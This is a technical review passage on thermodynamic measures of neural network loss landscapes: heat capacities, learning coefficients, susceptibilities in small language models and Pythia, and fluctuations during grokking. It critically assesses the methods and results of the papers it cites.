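The heat capacity here is closer to a count of examples. At any moment most of the walls are out of reach, and about one in 17 contributes appreciably to the loss. Jules and colleagues estimated the number of contributing examples as (Σℓ)²/Σℓ², where ℓ is the loss of one example, which equals m when m examples share the loss equally. This estimate matched the heat capacity from the gamma fit, as expected if the walls are independent (17.5 against 16.5 in the illustration). So the measured value of 10 to 30 is probably the number of examples that hold the decision boundary in place at a typical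 moment.

### Peaks from competing minima

Langevin noise at low temperature rarely carries a network from one minimum to another. Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Perspective*, avoided this difficulty with a method that chemists use for molecules. They searched for as many local minima as possible, treated each as a quadratic bowl, and added up the bowls' partition functions. A bowl with lowest loss E and curvatures k₁ to kₙ contributes an amount proportional to

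T^(n/2) exp(−E/T) / √(k₁ × … × kₙ).

The sum gives U and C at every temperature, and nothing has to cross a barrier.

The heat capacity peaks where two sets of minima are about equally likely. Suppose the two ten-dimensional bowls from the earlier comparison have curvatures of 4 and 1, and the sharper one is 0.14 deeper. Each bowl alone has a heat capacity of 5. At T = 0.02 the network is equally likely to be in either bowl, and the difference in loss between them adds p(1 − p)(0.14/T)² to the heat capacity, where p is the probability of the flatter bowl. This term is about 12, so the total is about 17. At T = 0.01 and T = 0.04 the total is back near 5. Doubling the heat capacity gives the number of directions in a single bowl, but at the peak it would give 34 instead of 10.

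Ballard and colleagues studied a network with three inputs, three hidden units, four outputs and 28 weights. It predicted which of four stable arrangements a relaxation program would reach from the starting positions of three atoms. They found 162 minima and three peaks, near T = 0.2, 9 and 20. To trace the peaks, they added minima to the sum in order of increasing loss. The two lowest minima were enough to produce the first peak, and the lowest 124 reproduced the second. The largest peak appeared when they added minimum 153, which has one nearly flat direction and therefore a very large volume.

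Ballard and colleagues acknowledge that the quadratic approximation fails at the largest peak, but it is already doubtful at the first. One of the 28 directions is exactly flat, because adding the same constant to all four output biases changes no prediction. Under this approximation, the other 27 would add 2.7 to the average loss at T = 0.2, whereas a network that gives all four outcomes equal probability has a loss of 1.4. The loss around a real minimum probably does not stay quadratic that far up, so the peaks show which minima would compete if it did.

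Their printed formula also gives each bowl a heat capacity of n instead of n/2, apparently because it still includes the kinetic energy of atoms. This raises the baseline but does not move the peaks if all the minima have the same number of curved directions. The size of the catalogue is a more serious limit, since the number of minima they found rose from 162 with three hidden units to 19,045 with six.

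### Counting the weight settings at every loss

The Wang-Landau algorithm does not need a catalogue. It estimates how many weight settings produce each value of the energy, a function Ω(E) called the density of states. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, applied it to small classifiers whose weights are all +1 or −1. Their energy is the number of misclassified training examples. Trying every setting is hopeless even with 100 weights, which have about 10³⁰ settings, so the algorithm takes a guided random walk:

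1. Set log Ω(E) to 0 at every energy, and choose an increment of 1.
2. Propose flipping some of the weights, which changes the energy from E to E′. Accept the change with probability Ω(E)/Ω(E′), or always if this ratio exceeds 1.
3. Add the increment to log Ω at the walk's current energy, and record the visit.
4. When the walk has visited all energies about equally often, halve the increment, clear the record and continue.
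5. Stop when the increment is negligible. Rescale Ω so that it adds up to the total number of weight settings.

Step 3 makes the walk less likely to return to energies it has visited often, which pushes it toward rare ones. Once the estimate is correct, the walk visits every energy equally often.

A single density gives the thermodynamic quantities at all temperatures, because

Z(T) = Σ Ω(E) exp(−E/T).

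The free energy follows directly from Z, and the heat capacity from the variance of the energy when each value has weight Ω(E) exp(−E/T).

For example, suppose a network has 100 binary weights and 20 training examples with random labels. Any weight setting gets each label wrong with probability ½, so on average Ω(E) is 2¹⁰⁰ times the probability of E heads in 20 coin tosses. At T = 1 the average energy is 5.4 errors, the free energy is −61.7 and the heat capacity is 3.9. The heat capacity peaks at 8.8 near T = 0.42 and falls to 0.09 at T = 0.1. It stays well below 50, half the number of weights, and would double with twice as many examples. When T is far below the energy of one error, errors are rare and the heat capacity approaches zero. LaMont and Wiggins find the same kind of freeze-out in a statistical model with integer parameters. Once there are enough data to identify a parameter's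 integer value, that parameter's contribution to the heat capacity falls from ½ to zero.

Mele and colleagues report densities rather than heat capacities, and focus on how these depend on the data. For a single-layer network with random inputs, the density is a bell curve centered on an error rate of one half. For images of the digits 0 and 1, it falls off almost linearly on both sides of the center, and unequal class sizes split the peak in two. In synthetic data with two widely separated clouds of points on opposite sides of the origin, most weight settings classify either every point correctly or every point incorrectly. Mislabeling some points moves the resulting peaks at the two extremes toward the center.

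These shapes affect the heat capacity, which at high temperature equals the variance of the density divided by T². With 60 examples, the variance is 15 if errors are independent, but 900 if half the weight settings are always right and the other half always wrong. The same network can therefore have a heat capacity 60 times as large on easy data as on random data.

### Typical solutions and trained networks

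As T approaches zero, the Gibbs distribution spreads evenly over all the weight settings with the fewest errors. If these settings resembled trained networks, landscape measurements would also describe the result of training. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tested this by estimating the joint density of training and test accuracy. The experiments used binary networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, in three architectures, on two image data sets with 30, 300 or 600 training examples.

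In all 18 combinations, the typical network with no training errors was less accurate on new images than networks trained by gradient descent. For the smallest architecture on handwritten digits, the typical network's accuracy was 28.5% with 30 examples, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent, and 75.0% with 600 examples, compared with 88.5%. The gap was smaller at 600 examples than at 30 for every architecture and data set, though it did not always shrink between 300 and 600. Pakman and colleagues use this trend to reconcile two earlier experiments. Random guessing on at most 32 examples had produced worse networks than SGD, whereas a molecular-dynamics study with more data had found that typical low-loss networks often did as well or better.

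This is strong evidence that the zero-temperature landscape and the optimizer can give different results, at least for small data sets. It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary networks, because binary weights require a modified form of gradient descent, and Pakman and colleagues caution that continuous weights may behave differently.

### Sample size as inverse temperature

The correspondence of LaMont and Wiggins, with sample size as inverse temperature, comes from the form of the Bayesian posterior. Let L(w) be the average negative log-likelihood of N observations, and let φ(w) be the prior, the distribution over weights before seeing any data. The posterior is proportional to φ(w) exp(−NL(w)), which is a Gibbs distribution with L as energy and T = 1/N, weighted by the prior. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, call this correspondence "just a pattern matching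 exercise". Since a small change in N changes T by −1/N² times as much, the heat capacity dU/dT becomes the learning capacity

C = −N² dU/dN.

For a regular model with p parameters and plenty of data, the posterior is concentrated near a quadratic minimum with loss L₀. Its width in each direction is proportional to N^(−1/2), so

−log Z = NL₀ + (p/2) log N + constant.

Differentiating with respect to N gives U = L₀ + p/(2N), and therefore C = p/2. Along a quartic direction, the posterior narrows only as N^(−1/4), so the coefficient of log N and the contribution to C are both ¼. A direction can also contribute more than ½. A loss that rises linearly from a sharp edge contributes 1, and LaMont and Wiggins work through a non-regular model whose heat capacity exceeds half its parameter count at every sample size.

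With temperature defined this way, U is approximately the test loss, because log Z(N) − log Z(N + 1) is the loss of the Bayesian prediction for one new observation. The learning capacity therefore measures how fast the test loss falls as the number of observations grows.

### Learning capacities of deep networks

The integral for Z is intractable for a deep network, so Chen, Chang and Chaudhari instead used the test loss of networks trained by SGD as U. For each sample size, they trained 100 networks on different subsets and from different initial weights. They then fitted a smooth curve to the losses and differentiated it. The table gives their results at the largest sample sizes.

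| Network | Data | Weights | Learning capacity | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 100 hidden units | MNIST, odd or even | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.09 |
| LeNet | MNIST, odd or even | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.04 |
| AllCNN | CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 0.53 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 0.43 |
| Recurrent network | WikiText-2 | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 5.53 |
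| LSTM | WikiText-2 | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 4.86 |

Every capacity is below 2% of the number of weights, whereas a regular model's would be 50%. The uncertainties are large, especially for MNIST, but far too small to explain the difference.

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari also propose using the capacity to choose between architectures, because they claim that a smaller capacity goes with a lower test loss. The support for this is weak. Only the MNIST pair in the table fits the claim, while on the other two data sets the network with the larger capacity has the lower loss. Averaged over sample sizes, the rank correlation between capacity and test loss was 0.40 on MNIST, 0.22 on CIFAR-10 and −0.03 on WikiText-2. Some correlation is also expected from theory, since the excess test loss in a regular model is C/N and so is proportional to the capacity at a given N. This also weakens another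 of their results, that the test loss shows no double descent when they plot it against capacity instead of the number of weights.

A better check is to compare the heat capacity with a count obtained another way. They compared it with an effective dimension that comes from a bound on generalization error and depends on the curvatures of the trained network. The two were of the same order of magnitude. Across sample sizes, their rank correlation was 0.99 for the fully connected network but only 0.2 for LeNet, which is indistinguishable from chance.

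The measured quantity is the slope of a learning curve, and it counts parameters only if the excess test loss falls as 1/N. If the excess loss were 2/√N, the capacity would be √N, rising from 50 at 2,500 examples to 500 at 250,000 without any change in the network. Most of the fitted capacities leveled off at large N, but the S-shaped curve that Chen, Chang and Chaudhari fitted has a plateau at each end, so the leveling off is partly an assumption of the fit. They report similar estimates from polynomial fits. Their method also gives capacities for random forests and nearest-neighbor classifiers, but the thermodynamic interpretation is only an analogy for those models because they have no weights to integrate over.

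### What changes the count

Even for a quadratic loss and a perfect sampler, the heat capacity depends on the prior. For a Gaussian model with a Gaussian prior worth N₀ observations, LaMont and Wiggins derive

C = (K/2)/(1 + N₀/N)²,

where K is the number of parameters. With K = 10 and N₀ = 100, the capacity is 1.25 at 100 observations, 4.05 at 900 and 4.90 at 10,000. The dependence disappears once the data outweigh the prior, but in a deep network that happens at a different N for every curvature. For a direction of curvature k and a prior of strength ε, the ratio ε/k takes the place of N₀. Suppose that five directions have curvature 1 and five have curvature 0.0001. At 10,000 observations the capacity is 3.1 if ε = 1 and 4.95 if ε = 0.01. Any count of constrained directions therefore needs a statement of the prior, and with curvatures spread over many orders of magnitude there may be no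 range of priors over which the count is stable.

Rescaling the weights does not change the heat capacity, nor does any smooth change of variables that stretches or squeezes distances near the minimum by only a limited factor. Other changes of variables can alter it. For example, replacing w with v|v| turns the loss w² into v⁴. The model can still represent the same functions, but a uniform prior on v gives this direction a heat capacity of ¼, while a uniform prior on w gives ½. Converting the prior to match the new variable would restore the ½. Langevin noise of equal strength on every stored weight corresponds to a uniform prior on those weights, so the result can depend on which variables the programmer chose to store.

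Capacity depends less on network size than equipartition suggests, and it depends heavily on the data. The recurrent network in the table has 45 times as many weights as the Wide ResNet and nearly the same capacity, although the tasks differ. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari trained the fully connected network on synthetic inputs and varied how many dimensions the inputs effectively filled. Its capacity was 1,117 on the hardest version and 70 on the easiest, with 78,902 weights in both cases.

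All of this assumes that the sampler reaches equilibrium, which can be hard to verify. Suppose Langevin dynamics starts at the bottom of a bowl with five directions of curvature 4 and five of curvature 0.001. After 100 units of time, the samples have hardly spread along the flat directions, and the slope of average loss against temperature gives a heat capacity of 3.0. After 2,000 units it gives 4.95. The average loss is proportional to T in both cases, so a straight line doesn't show that the sampler has reached equilibrium. Comparing the slope with the variance barely helps, since after 100 units the variance across repeated runs gives 2.6, close to the slope's 3.0.

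Jules and colleagues saw something similar when they skipped the initial training and started the noise from random weights. The loss never became stationary, and its average grew only as the 0.22 power of T, yet its variance still matched the equilibrium formula. For their main results they used only temperatures at which the run was at least 100 times as long as the correlation time of the loss, which rules out very low temperatures. At high temperatures the loss spiked or drifted, and the step size began to affect the results.

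The same problem is harder to diagnose in larger networks. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari also estimated U with SGLD, adding data during the run and assuming equilibrium after 20 epochs at each new sample size. The capacities were much larger than those from SGD-trained networks. They attribute the difference to noise in the slope of U, and suspect that SGD also settles into a narrower distribution than SGLD. But the two procedures average different losses. One uses the negative log-probability of the correct label, and the other uses one minus that probability. Without a run long enough to show that the SGLD values have stopped changing, there is no way to tell how much of the discrepancy comes from the optimizer, the estimator or poor sampling.

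Wang-Landau sampling has a stopping rule, but a run can take weeks to reach it. The slowest run by Pakman and colleagues took 645 hours for a network of 151,862 binary weights and 600 training examples. In the case where they compared four independent runs, the densities still differed visibly. The shape of the landscape can also make sampling harder. *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network* (2025) describes a low-loss region that becomes spiky near the interpolation threshold, with spikes that help gradient descent but can also act as traps.

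## Free energy and susceptibilities sampled around a trained model

Researchers can sample the weights close to one trained language model, though not its whole loss landscape. The theory for this comes from Watanabe, who derived how the free energy of a singular model grows with the amount of data. Researchers use this local sampling to estimate the model's learning coefficient and to measure susceptibilities, which connect parts of the network with parts of its training text.

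### When a less accurate solution has the lower free energy

Take a minimum w* of the loss and a small region around it. The Bayesian posterior gives this region a weight Z, the integral of exp(−nL(w)) times the prior, where n is the number of observations and L is the average loss per observation. For large n, Watanabe's expansion, as *Patterning* states it, is

F = −log Z ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

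plus a remainder that stays bounded. Here λ is the learning coefficient at w*, and m is a second geometric constant that equals 1 for a quadratic bowl. Most applications keep only the first two terms. With L as the energy and T = 1/n, this F is the free energy U − TS divided by T.

The λ log n term comes from the volume of low-loss weights. The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. With n observations, the posterior concentrates mostly on weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. The volume of that region is proportional to n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log n. A quadratic bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2. If the loss is (u + v)², the low-loss weights form a strip whose width shrinks as √ε, so λ is ½ even though there are two weights.

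Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.15 and λ = 10, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 40.

| Observations n | F of the simple solution | F of the accurate solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 219 | 376 |
| 5,125 | 854 | 854 |
| 10,000 | 1,592 | 1,368 |

The posterior puts more weight on the simple solution until n reaches about 5,125. Beyond that, the accuracy term outweighs the complexity term, because n grows faster than log n. The switch is abrupt, with odds of about 80 to 1 in favor of the simple solution a hundred observations before the crossover and about 80 to 1 against it a hundred after. The crossover point is less certain, since a difference of 10 in the neglected terms would move it by about 230 observations.

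When two solutions have exactly the same loss, only λ matters, and the odds in favor of the simpler one are n raised to the difference in λ. With 10,000 observations, a difference of 1 gives odds of 10,000 to 1.

### The learning coefficient as a heat capacity

The volume law also fixes how the loss fluctuates. If the volume within ε of the minimum grows as ε^λ, then under a Gibbs distribution the excess loss ε has a density proportional to

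ε^(λ − 1) exp(−ε/T).

This is the gamma distribution that Jules and colleagues fitted to their thermal noise, with λ replacing half the number of directions. Its mean is λT and its variance is λT², so both definitions of heat capacity give λ. The learning capacity from the previous section is the same quantity, although LaMont and Wiggins use a scale twice as large for the learning coefficient.

### Noisy sampling with a restoring force

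To estimate λ for a trained network, researchers usually run SGLD from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights:

1. Record the loss at the checkpoint w*, and choose a temperature 1/(nβ) and a restoring strength γ.
2. Update the weights by Δw = −(η/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √η ξ, where η is the step size and ξ is Gaussian noise of variance 1. The first term pulls toward lower loss, and the second pulls back toward the checkpoint.
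3. Discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest, usually over several independent runs.
4. Subtract the checkpoint's loss and divide by the temperature: λ̂ = nβ(⟨L⟩ − L(w*)).

The last step divides the excess loss by the temperature, whereas a heat capacity is the slope of one against the other. They agree only if the excess loss is proportional to temperature, and the restoring force spoils this. A quadratic direction of curvature k contributes

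½ × nβk/(nβk + γ)

to the estimate. With k = 4, nβ = 50 and γ = 200, as in an earlier example, the contribution is ¼ instead of ½, and the fluctuation formula gives only ⅛.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the general relation: the derivative of the learning coefficient estimate with respect to log(nβ) equals the estimate minus the heat capacity. The estimate and the heat capacity are equal only on a plateau, where changing the temperature does not change the estimate. The paper reports no plateau in Pythia-1B, a public language model. Between nβ/γ = 10,000 and 1,000,000, the estimate for a typical component grew as the 0.6 power of this ratio, so by the relation above the heat capacity was only 40% of the estimate. Reports of a learning coefficient for such a network therefore need to state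 the temperature and restoring strength.

The estimator can be checked directly on models whose learning coefficient λ is known. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested it on linear networks that pass 100 inputs through a bottleneck of r units. Theory predicts λ = 100r − 0.5r², and the fitted curve was 87.3r − 0.43r². The curve had the right shape, but both of its terms were about 13% too small.

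The estimator did worse on polynomials of degree d, for which λ should be close to d/2. The estimates were lower than this, and lower still when the inputs came from a narrower interval. The restoring force is a more likely cause than Lakkapragada's suggestion that different coefficients can produce the same function on a short interval, because two different polynomials cannot agree on the whole of any interval. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the loss has a curvature of about 10⁻⁷ in the coefficient of x¹⁰. With 500 observations and γ = 1, that direction contributes less than 0.0001 to the estimate, even though the data determine the coefficient.

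### How far the samples move

Calling these methods "local" assumes that the sampled networks still behave like the trained one. Ji and colleagues checked this in Pythia-1B on a bracket task, in which the model reads a string of nested brackets and predicts the next closing one. They sampled five single components and the full model at four checkpoints, twice each, and counted a run as local if it ended with the model's predictions almost unchanged. The last column gives the fully trained model's loss when all its weights vary, compared with 1.38 before sampling.

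| Sampler setting | Distance moved, relative to typical weight size | Local runs | Full-model loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak restoring force, nβ = 1.77 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 636, step size 0.00001 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 636, step size 0.0001 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| γ = 1,000,000, step size 0.0000001 | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

In the first row the sampler has practically destroyed the model, since guessing uniformly among its 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. The estimate then mainly measures how much lower the trained model's loss is than a ruined model's. Across the 154 saved checkpoints of Pythia-1B, the full-model estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the ordinary loss. A learning coefficient that rises during training can therefore simply reflect the falling loss, though this explanation fitted much less well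 after the first 2,000 steps.

In the second row, the loss fell below its starting value because the checkpoint was not at a minimum for this task and the sampler fine-tuned it. The estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 conditions, which is impossible for the exponent of a shrinking volume. A strong enough restoring force keeps the weights close to the checkpoint, but it also overwhelms the slope of the loss, so the samples reflect only the restoring force.

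Rankings are more robust than absolute values. When Ji and colleagues averaged only the last 60 draws of each run instead of every step, the estimates typically rose by a factor of 1.9, but the order of the components hardly changed (correlation 0.994). For their main results, they replaced SGLD with small random displacements, discarded any that changed the predictions too much, and weighted the rest by the Gibbs factor. They used the divergence of the displaced model's predictions from the checkpoint's as the energy. This makes the checkpoint an exact minimum, so the estimate cannot be negative, but it now measures how strongly the data constrain the predictions, whether or not these are correct.

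### Waiting times before grokking

In chemistry, the Arrhenius law gives the average wait for a reaction as an exponential function of the energy barrier divided by the temperature. Lakkapragada tested whether a network's free energy after memorizing its examples, minus its free energy after grokking, predicts the wait between the two states. The networks learned addition modulo 53 from 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs. Of 500 networks, 168 (33.6%) grokked. Among these, a larger difference went with a shorter wait, but a straight-line fit to the logarithm of the wait explained little of the variation.

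Lakkapragada considers the negative slope consistent with the hypothesis. In the printed formula, however, the wait grows exponentially with this same difference, so the slope should be positive. A negative slope would mean that networks with more free energy to lose switch sooner, which is a reasonable idea but a different hypothesis.

The Arrhenius law also depends on the height of the barrier, which the free energy difference between the end states does not determine. Lakkapragada leaves a method for estimating the barrier to future work. Excluding the 332 networks that never grokked removes the longest waits, which can distort the slope. Both states fit the training data, so most of the free energy difference comes from λ log n. With about 1,124 training pairs, an error of 1 in measuring λ changes the free energy by 7.

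A second experiment used 60 tiny networks that learn to store more features than they have dimensions and reorganize abruptly as they learn. The slope was positive, but it became negative when a cruder method was used to detect the transitions. Lakkapragada calls this result inconclusive. Together, the two experiments give almost no support to an exponential law for waiting times.

### Susceptibility to a change in the training text

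A language model predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, from the text before it. The push that Baker and colleagues consider replaces a small fraction h of the training text with text from another source, such as computer code. This changes the energy from L to L + hΔL, where ΔL is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the old. The quantity they observe belongs to one component C of the network, usually an attention head, which is a unit that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. They define φ_C as the rise in the loss when the weights of C move and all others stay at their trained values. The susceptibility is

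χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ_C⟩/dh = −Cov(φ_C, ΔL),

where the average and the covariance run over weights sampled near the checkpoint. The new text can also be a single token y after a context x, in which case ΔL is the loss on that token minus the average loss. The same sampled weights therefore give a head's susceptibility to every token.

Once the average over tokens has been subtracted, a negative susceptibility means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss tend to raise the loss on this token too, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive value means that such changes make the token more likely, so the head normally makes it less likely. Baker and colleagues call these cases expression and suppression, respectively. Susceptibilities correlated very little with the loss on a token or with the change in that loss after removing a head, so they measure something different from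 both.

Baker and colleagues measured a transformer (the standard design for language models) with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. They arranged each layer's susceptibilities in a table, with a row for every token and a column for every head, and looked for the combinations of heads that varied most. One combination accounted for 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. The next accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it picks out the induction circuit, a group of heads that continues repeated sequences, for example by predicting "cat" after "the cat … the". An early head attends to the preceding token, and a later head uses that information to find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The second combination contrasts tokens that complete such repetitions with tokens that end words.

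The method recovered a circuit that some of the same researchers had already identified in this model, which is a useful check. A pattern that accounts for so little of the variance could still be sensitive to the sampler, so evidence from other models and from interventions matters.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, for 780,000 tokens in context from 13 kinds of text. They removed the part common to all tokens, linked each token to its nearest neighbors, and found 510 clusters with many links inside and few leading out. One cluster contains the exponent 2 in expressions such as "a ** 2", and another contains the commas in lists of email addresses. Asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for emphasis belong to different clusters, so the clusters reflect context as well as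 the token itself.

Half of the clusters matched a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at once. The autoencoders came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, so the match does not depend on the peculiarities of one model's weights. The match is weaker evidence if unrelated groups of tokens would often meet the same criterion. The clusters also remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

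Gordon and colleagues draw an analogy between the clusters and spectral lines, and explain the clusters by breaking down the true next-token probabilities into patterns they call modes. Because a covariance is linear, the susceptibility to a token is a weighted sum of the responses to these modes, and tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities. The mathematics is correct, but the true probabilities are unknown, so nobody can compute the modes for real text and check that each cluster corresponds to one.

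### Reweighting the data to steer a network

If χ is the matrix of responses to many changes in the data, a small change dh shifts the observed averages by dμ = χ dh. *Patterning* inverts this relation to find the smallest change in the data that would produce a desired shift, dh = χ⁺ dμ. Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which generalizes the inverse to matrices that may not have one. Strengthening the induction circuit this way means giving more weight to the tokens that the second combination associates with it.

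The researchers retrained the 3-million-parameter model with these tokens counted zero, one, two or four times in the loss, using four random seeds per weighting. Induction heads almost entirely failed to form when the tokens were left out of the loss. When the tokens counted two or four times, the heads formed earlier and more strongly than in ordinary training. Models with the ordinary weighting usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with fourfold weighting often had three.

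These interventions show that the susceptibilities had found tokens that matter for the circuit. They are weaker evidence about the thermodynamics, because a network that isn't rewarded for completing repetitions is unlikely to learn to do so, and one would expect the same result from selecting repeated sequences with a simple rule. Testing the response formula itself would require predicting the size of the shift as well as its direction.

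The second experiment is harder to explain. Small transformers learned to judge whether strings of parentheses are correctly nested. The training data left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, so a network could reach perfect accuracy either by checking the nesting or by counting. Accuracy on the omitted strings is near 1 if the network learned to check nesting and near 0 if it learned to count. The plan was to add training strings that both rules label correctly but that would raise the learning coefficient of the unwanted solution, and therefore its free energy.

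| Training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on λ | Mean accuracy on the missing strings, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | raise λ for nesting | rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings | raise λ for counting | fell for both, most for nesting | 0.497 |

Both additions moved the networks in the intended direction, and the first eliminated the nesting solution. But the second lowered a coefficient it was supposed to raise. *Patterning* suggests that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation.

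The formula may also be missing a term. The susceptibility keeps the original loss as the observed quantity, whereas the learning coefficient on the new data uses the new loss. In the earlier example, the direction of curvature 4 contributes 0.25 to the estimate when nβ = 50 and γ = 200. If the new data raise the curvature to 4.4, the contribution rises to 0.262 when measured with the new loss but falls to 0.238 when measured with the original loss. The susceptibility therefore has the wrong sign in this case, even for an infinitesimal change.

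### What the posterior favors and what SGD finds

Watanabe's expansion is a theorem about the posterior in the limit of many independent observations. The susceptibility formula is exact for the distribution it describes. Neither involves SGD, so using them to explain which solution training produces requires assuming that SGD tends to find what the posterior favors. *Patterning* treats this as a hypothesis with some evidence, and offers its own experiments as further support.

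The parenthesis experiment supports the weak version of the claim, that SGD finds a solution more often when its free energy is lowered relative to another's. It is evidence against the strong version, that training runs resemble draws from the posterior. On the original data, some networks learned to count and others to check nesting. If the networks were draws from the posterior and the two rules had equal losses, a difference of 1 in λ with 10,000 observations would leave about one network in 10,000 with the more complex rule. A mix of outcomes would therefore require the two free energies to be almost equal. It is more likely that the initial weights and the order of the data decide many of the runs. Pakman and colleagues' results on binary networks are also evidence against the strong version, because the typical network with no training errors was less accurate than those that gradient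 descent found.

Timing is a further difficulty. In the expansion, a more complex solution takes over as the number of examples n grows, but that number usually stays the same during training. The networks in the waiting-time experiment grokked with the same 1,124 pairs throughout, so the posterior for those pairs did not change from one step to the next. The posterior may favor the solution that a network eventually reaches, but predicting when the network will reach it requires a separate theory of how SGD moves.

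### Learning coefficients and ablation in Pythia-1B

If a component is important for a task, the data should constrain its weights more tightly. Ji and colleagues tested this on the bracket task for all 128 attention heads and the 16 other blocks of Pythia-1B. They first used interventions alone to identify 26 components that carry out the task. One group of these tracks which brackets are open. Removing this information from the group's output cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random information of the same size had almost no effect.

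They then compared the learning coefficient of each component with the effect of ablation, which sets the component's output to zero. In the fully trained model, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64. At the temperature they used, though, the estimated learning coefficients ranked components almost identically to the average curvature of the loss (correlation 0.997), a much older measure of importance. This comparison used displacements of about a tenth of the typical weight size, at which terms beyond curvature typically changed the average loss by less than 1%. When the displacements were twice as large, the change was about 2.5%. The case for learning coefficients over simpler measures is that they also register how the loss departs from a quadratic, but the departure was small at these scales.

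During training, changes in a component's curvature followed changes in its ablation effect with a typical correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend common to the whole model, because replacing the component's own ablation effect with the median over all components gave 0.50. At a lower temperature, where the estimate comes closer to counting directions, the relation was more specific to each component, with a correlation of 0.40 for the component's own effect and 0.13 for the median. But for the 26 components that perform the task, the correlation with their own effects was only 0.09, because their influence grew mostly along directions that the data already constrained, which does not change the count.

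The correlation was 0.64 on the bracket task but 0.16 on brackets in ordinary text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit. Both values come from the main runs, in which the sampler scaled each displacement to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. When it used one small absolute displacement for all weights, the correlations were 0.86 on the bracket task and 0.56 on ordinary text.

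## Variation across repeated runs during grokking

Local sampling randomly perturbs the weights of one trained network. Many researchers who study grokking instead train the same network many times and treat the differences between runs as thermal fluctuations. This gives a heat capacity and a susceptibility at every stage of training, including when the network starts to generalize. Chen and colleagues have taken this approach furthest, measuring five critical exponents and predicting them with a renormalization calculation.

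### Addition on a clock with 97 hours

Chen and colleagues train networks on addition modulo 97, which discards multiples of 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. They use a random half of the 9,409 ordered pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing. A network can fit the training pairs by memorizing each answer, but that doesn't help with the test pairs. When a network groks, its test accuracy stays low at first and rises much later, within a narrow range of epochs.

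A rule that works for every pair turns the numbers into angles. Place the numbers at equal distances around a circle, and let a and b be the angles of the two being added. A unit that squares its input can compute (cos a + cos b)², which contains

2 cos a cos b = cos(a + b) + cos(a − b).

The first term depends on the sum, which wraps around the circle as modular addition does. Units with different starting angles can cancel the second term. The network in this study has 500 of these squaring units between 194 inputs and 97 outputs, with 145,500 weights in total.

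The length of the delay depends mostly on the amount of training data and weight decay. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted a power law to 384 configurations of a network with two hidden layers. Doubling the training data cut the time to generalization by about three quarters, doubling the weight decay cut it by about a third, and doubling the width made little difference. The fit explained 73% of the variation.

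### Thirty runs in place of a heat bath

Chen and colleagues did 30 training runs with AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights directly. With their learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 15, AdamW shrinks every weight by 1.5% at each step before applying the gradient update. All 30 runs reached 99% test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182.

Every step used the whole training set, so an epoch is a single step and there is no batch noise. The derivation for SGD therefore gives a temperature of zero throughout these runs, and all the variation between them comes from their starting weights and data.

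Chen and colleagues treat the epoch as inverse temperature and the variance of the loss as a heat capacity. They also take S, the sum of the squared weights, as the order parameter and its variance across runs as the susceptibility. Weight decay acts as an external field, because weight decay with coefficient λ adds (λ/2)S to the loss. They concede that AdamW does not literally add this term, and they note that S, unlike magnetization, is nonzero on both sides of the transition.

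These variances could arise simply from differences in timing. Suppose all 30 runs follow the same curve but at different times. The variance of S at a given epoch is then the variance of the timing times the square of the slope of S. A range of 12 epochs among 30 runs suggests a standard deviation of about 3 epochs, so the variance of S would be 900 where S changes by 10 per epoch and 36 where it changes by 2. The "susceptibility" would peak where S changes fastest, whether or not the network responds to anything. Aligning the runs' transitions before taking the variance would show how much of the peak is due to timing.

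Chen and colleagues trained networks at weight decays of 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17, so their data also allow a test of the fluctuation formula. If the epoch is an inverse temperature, the response of S to weight decay, divided by the variance of S, should grow in proportion to the epoch. Chen and colleagues do not report this ratio.

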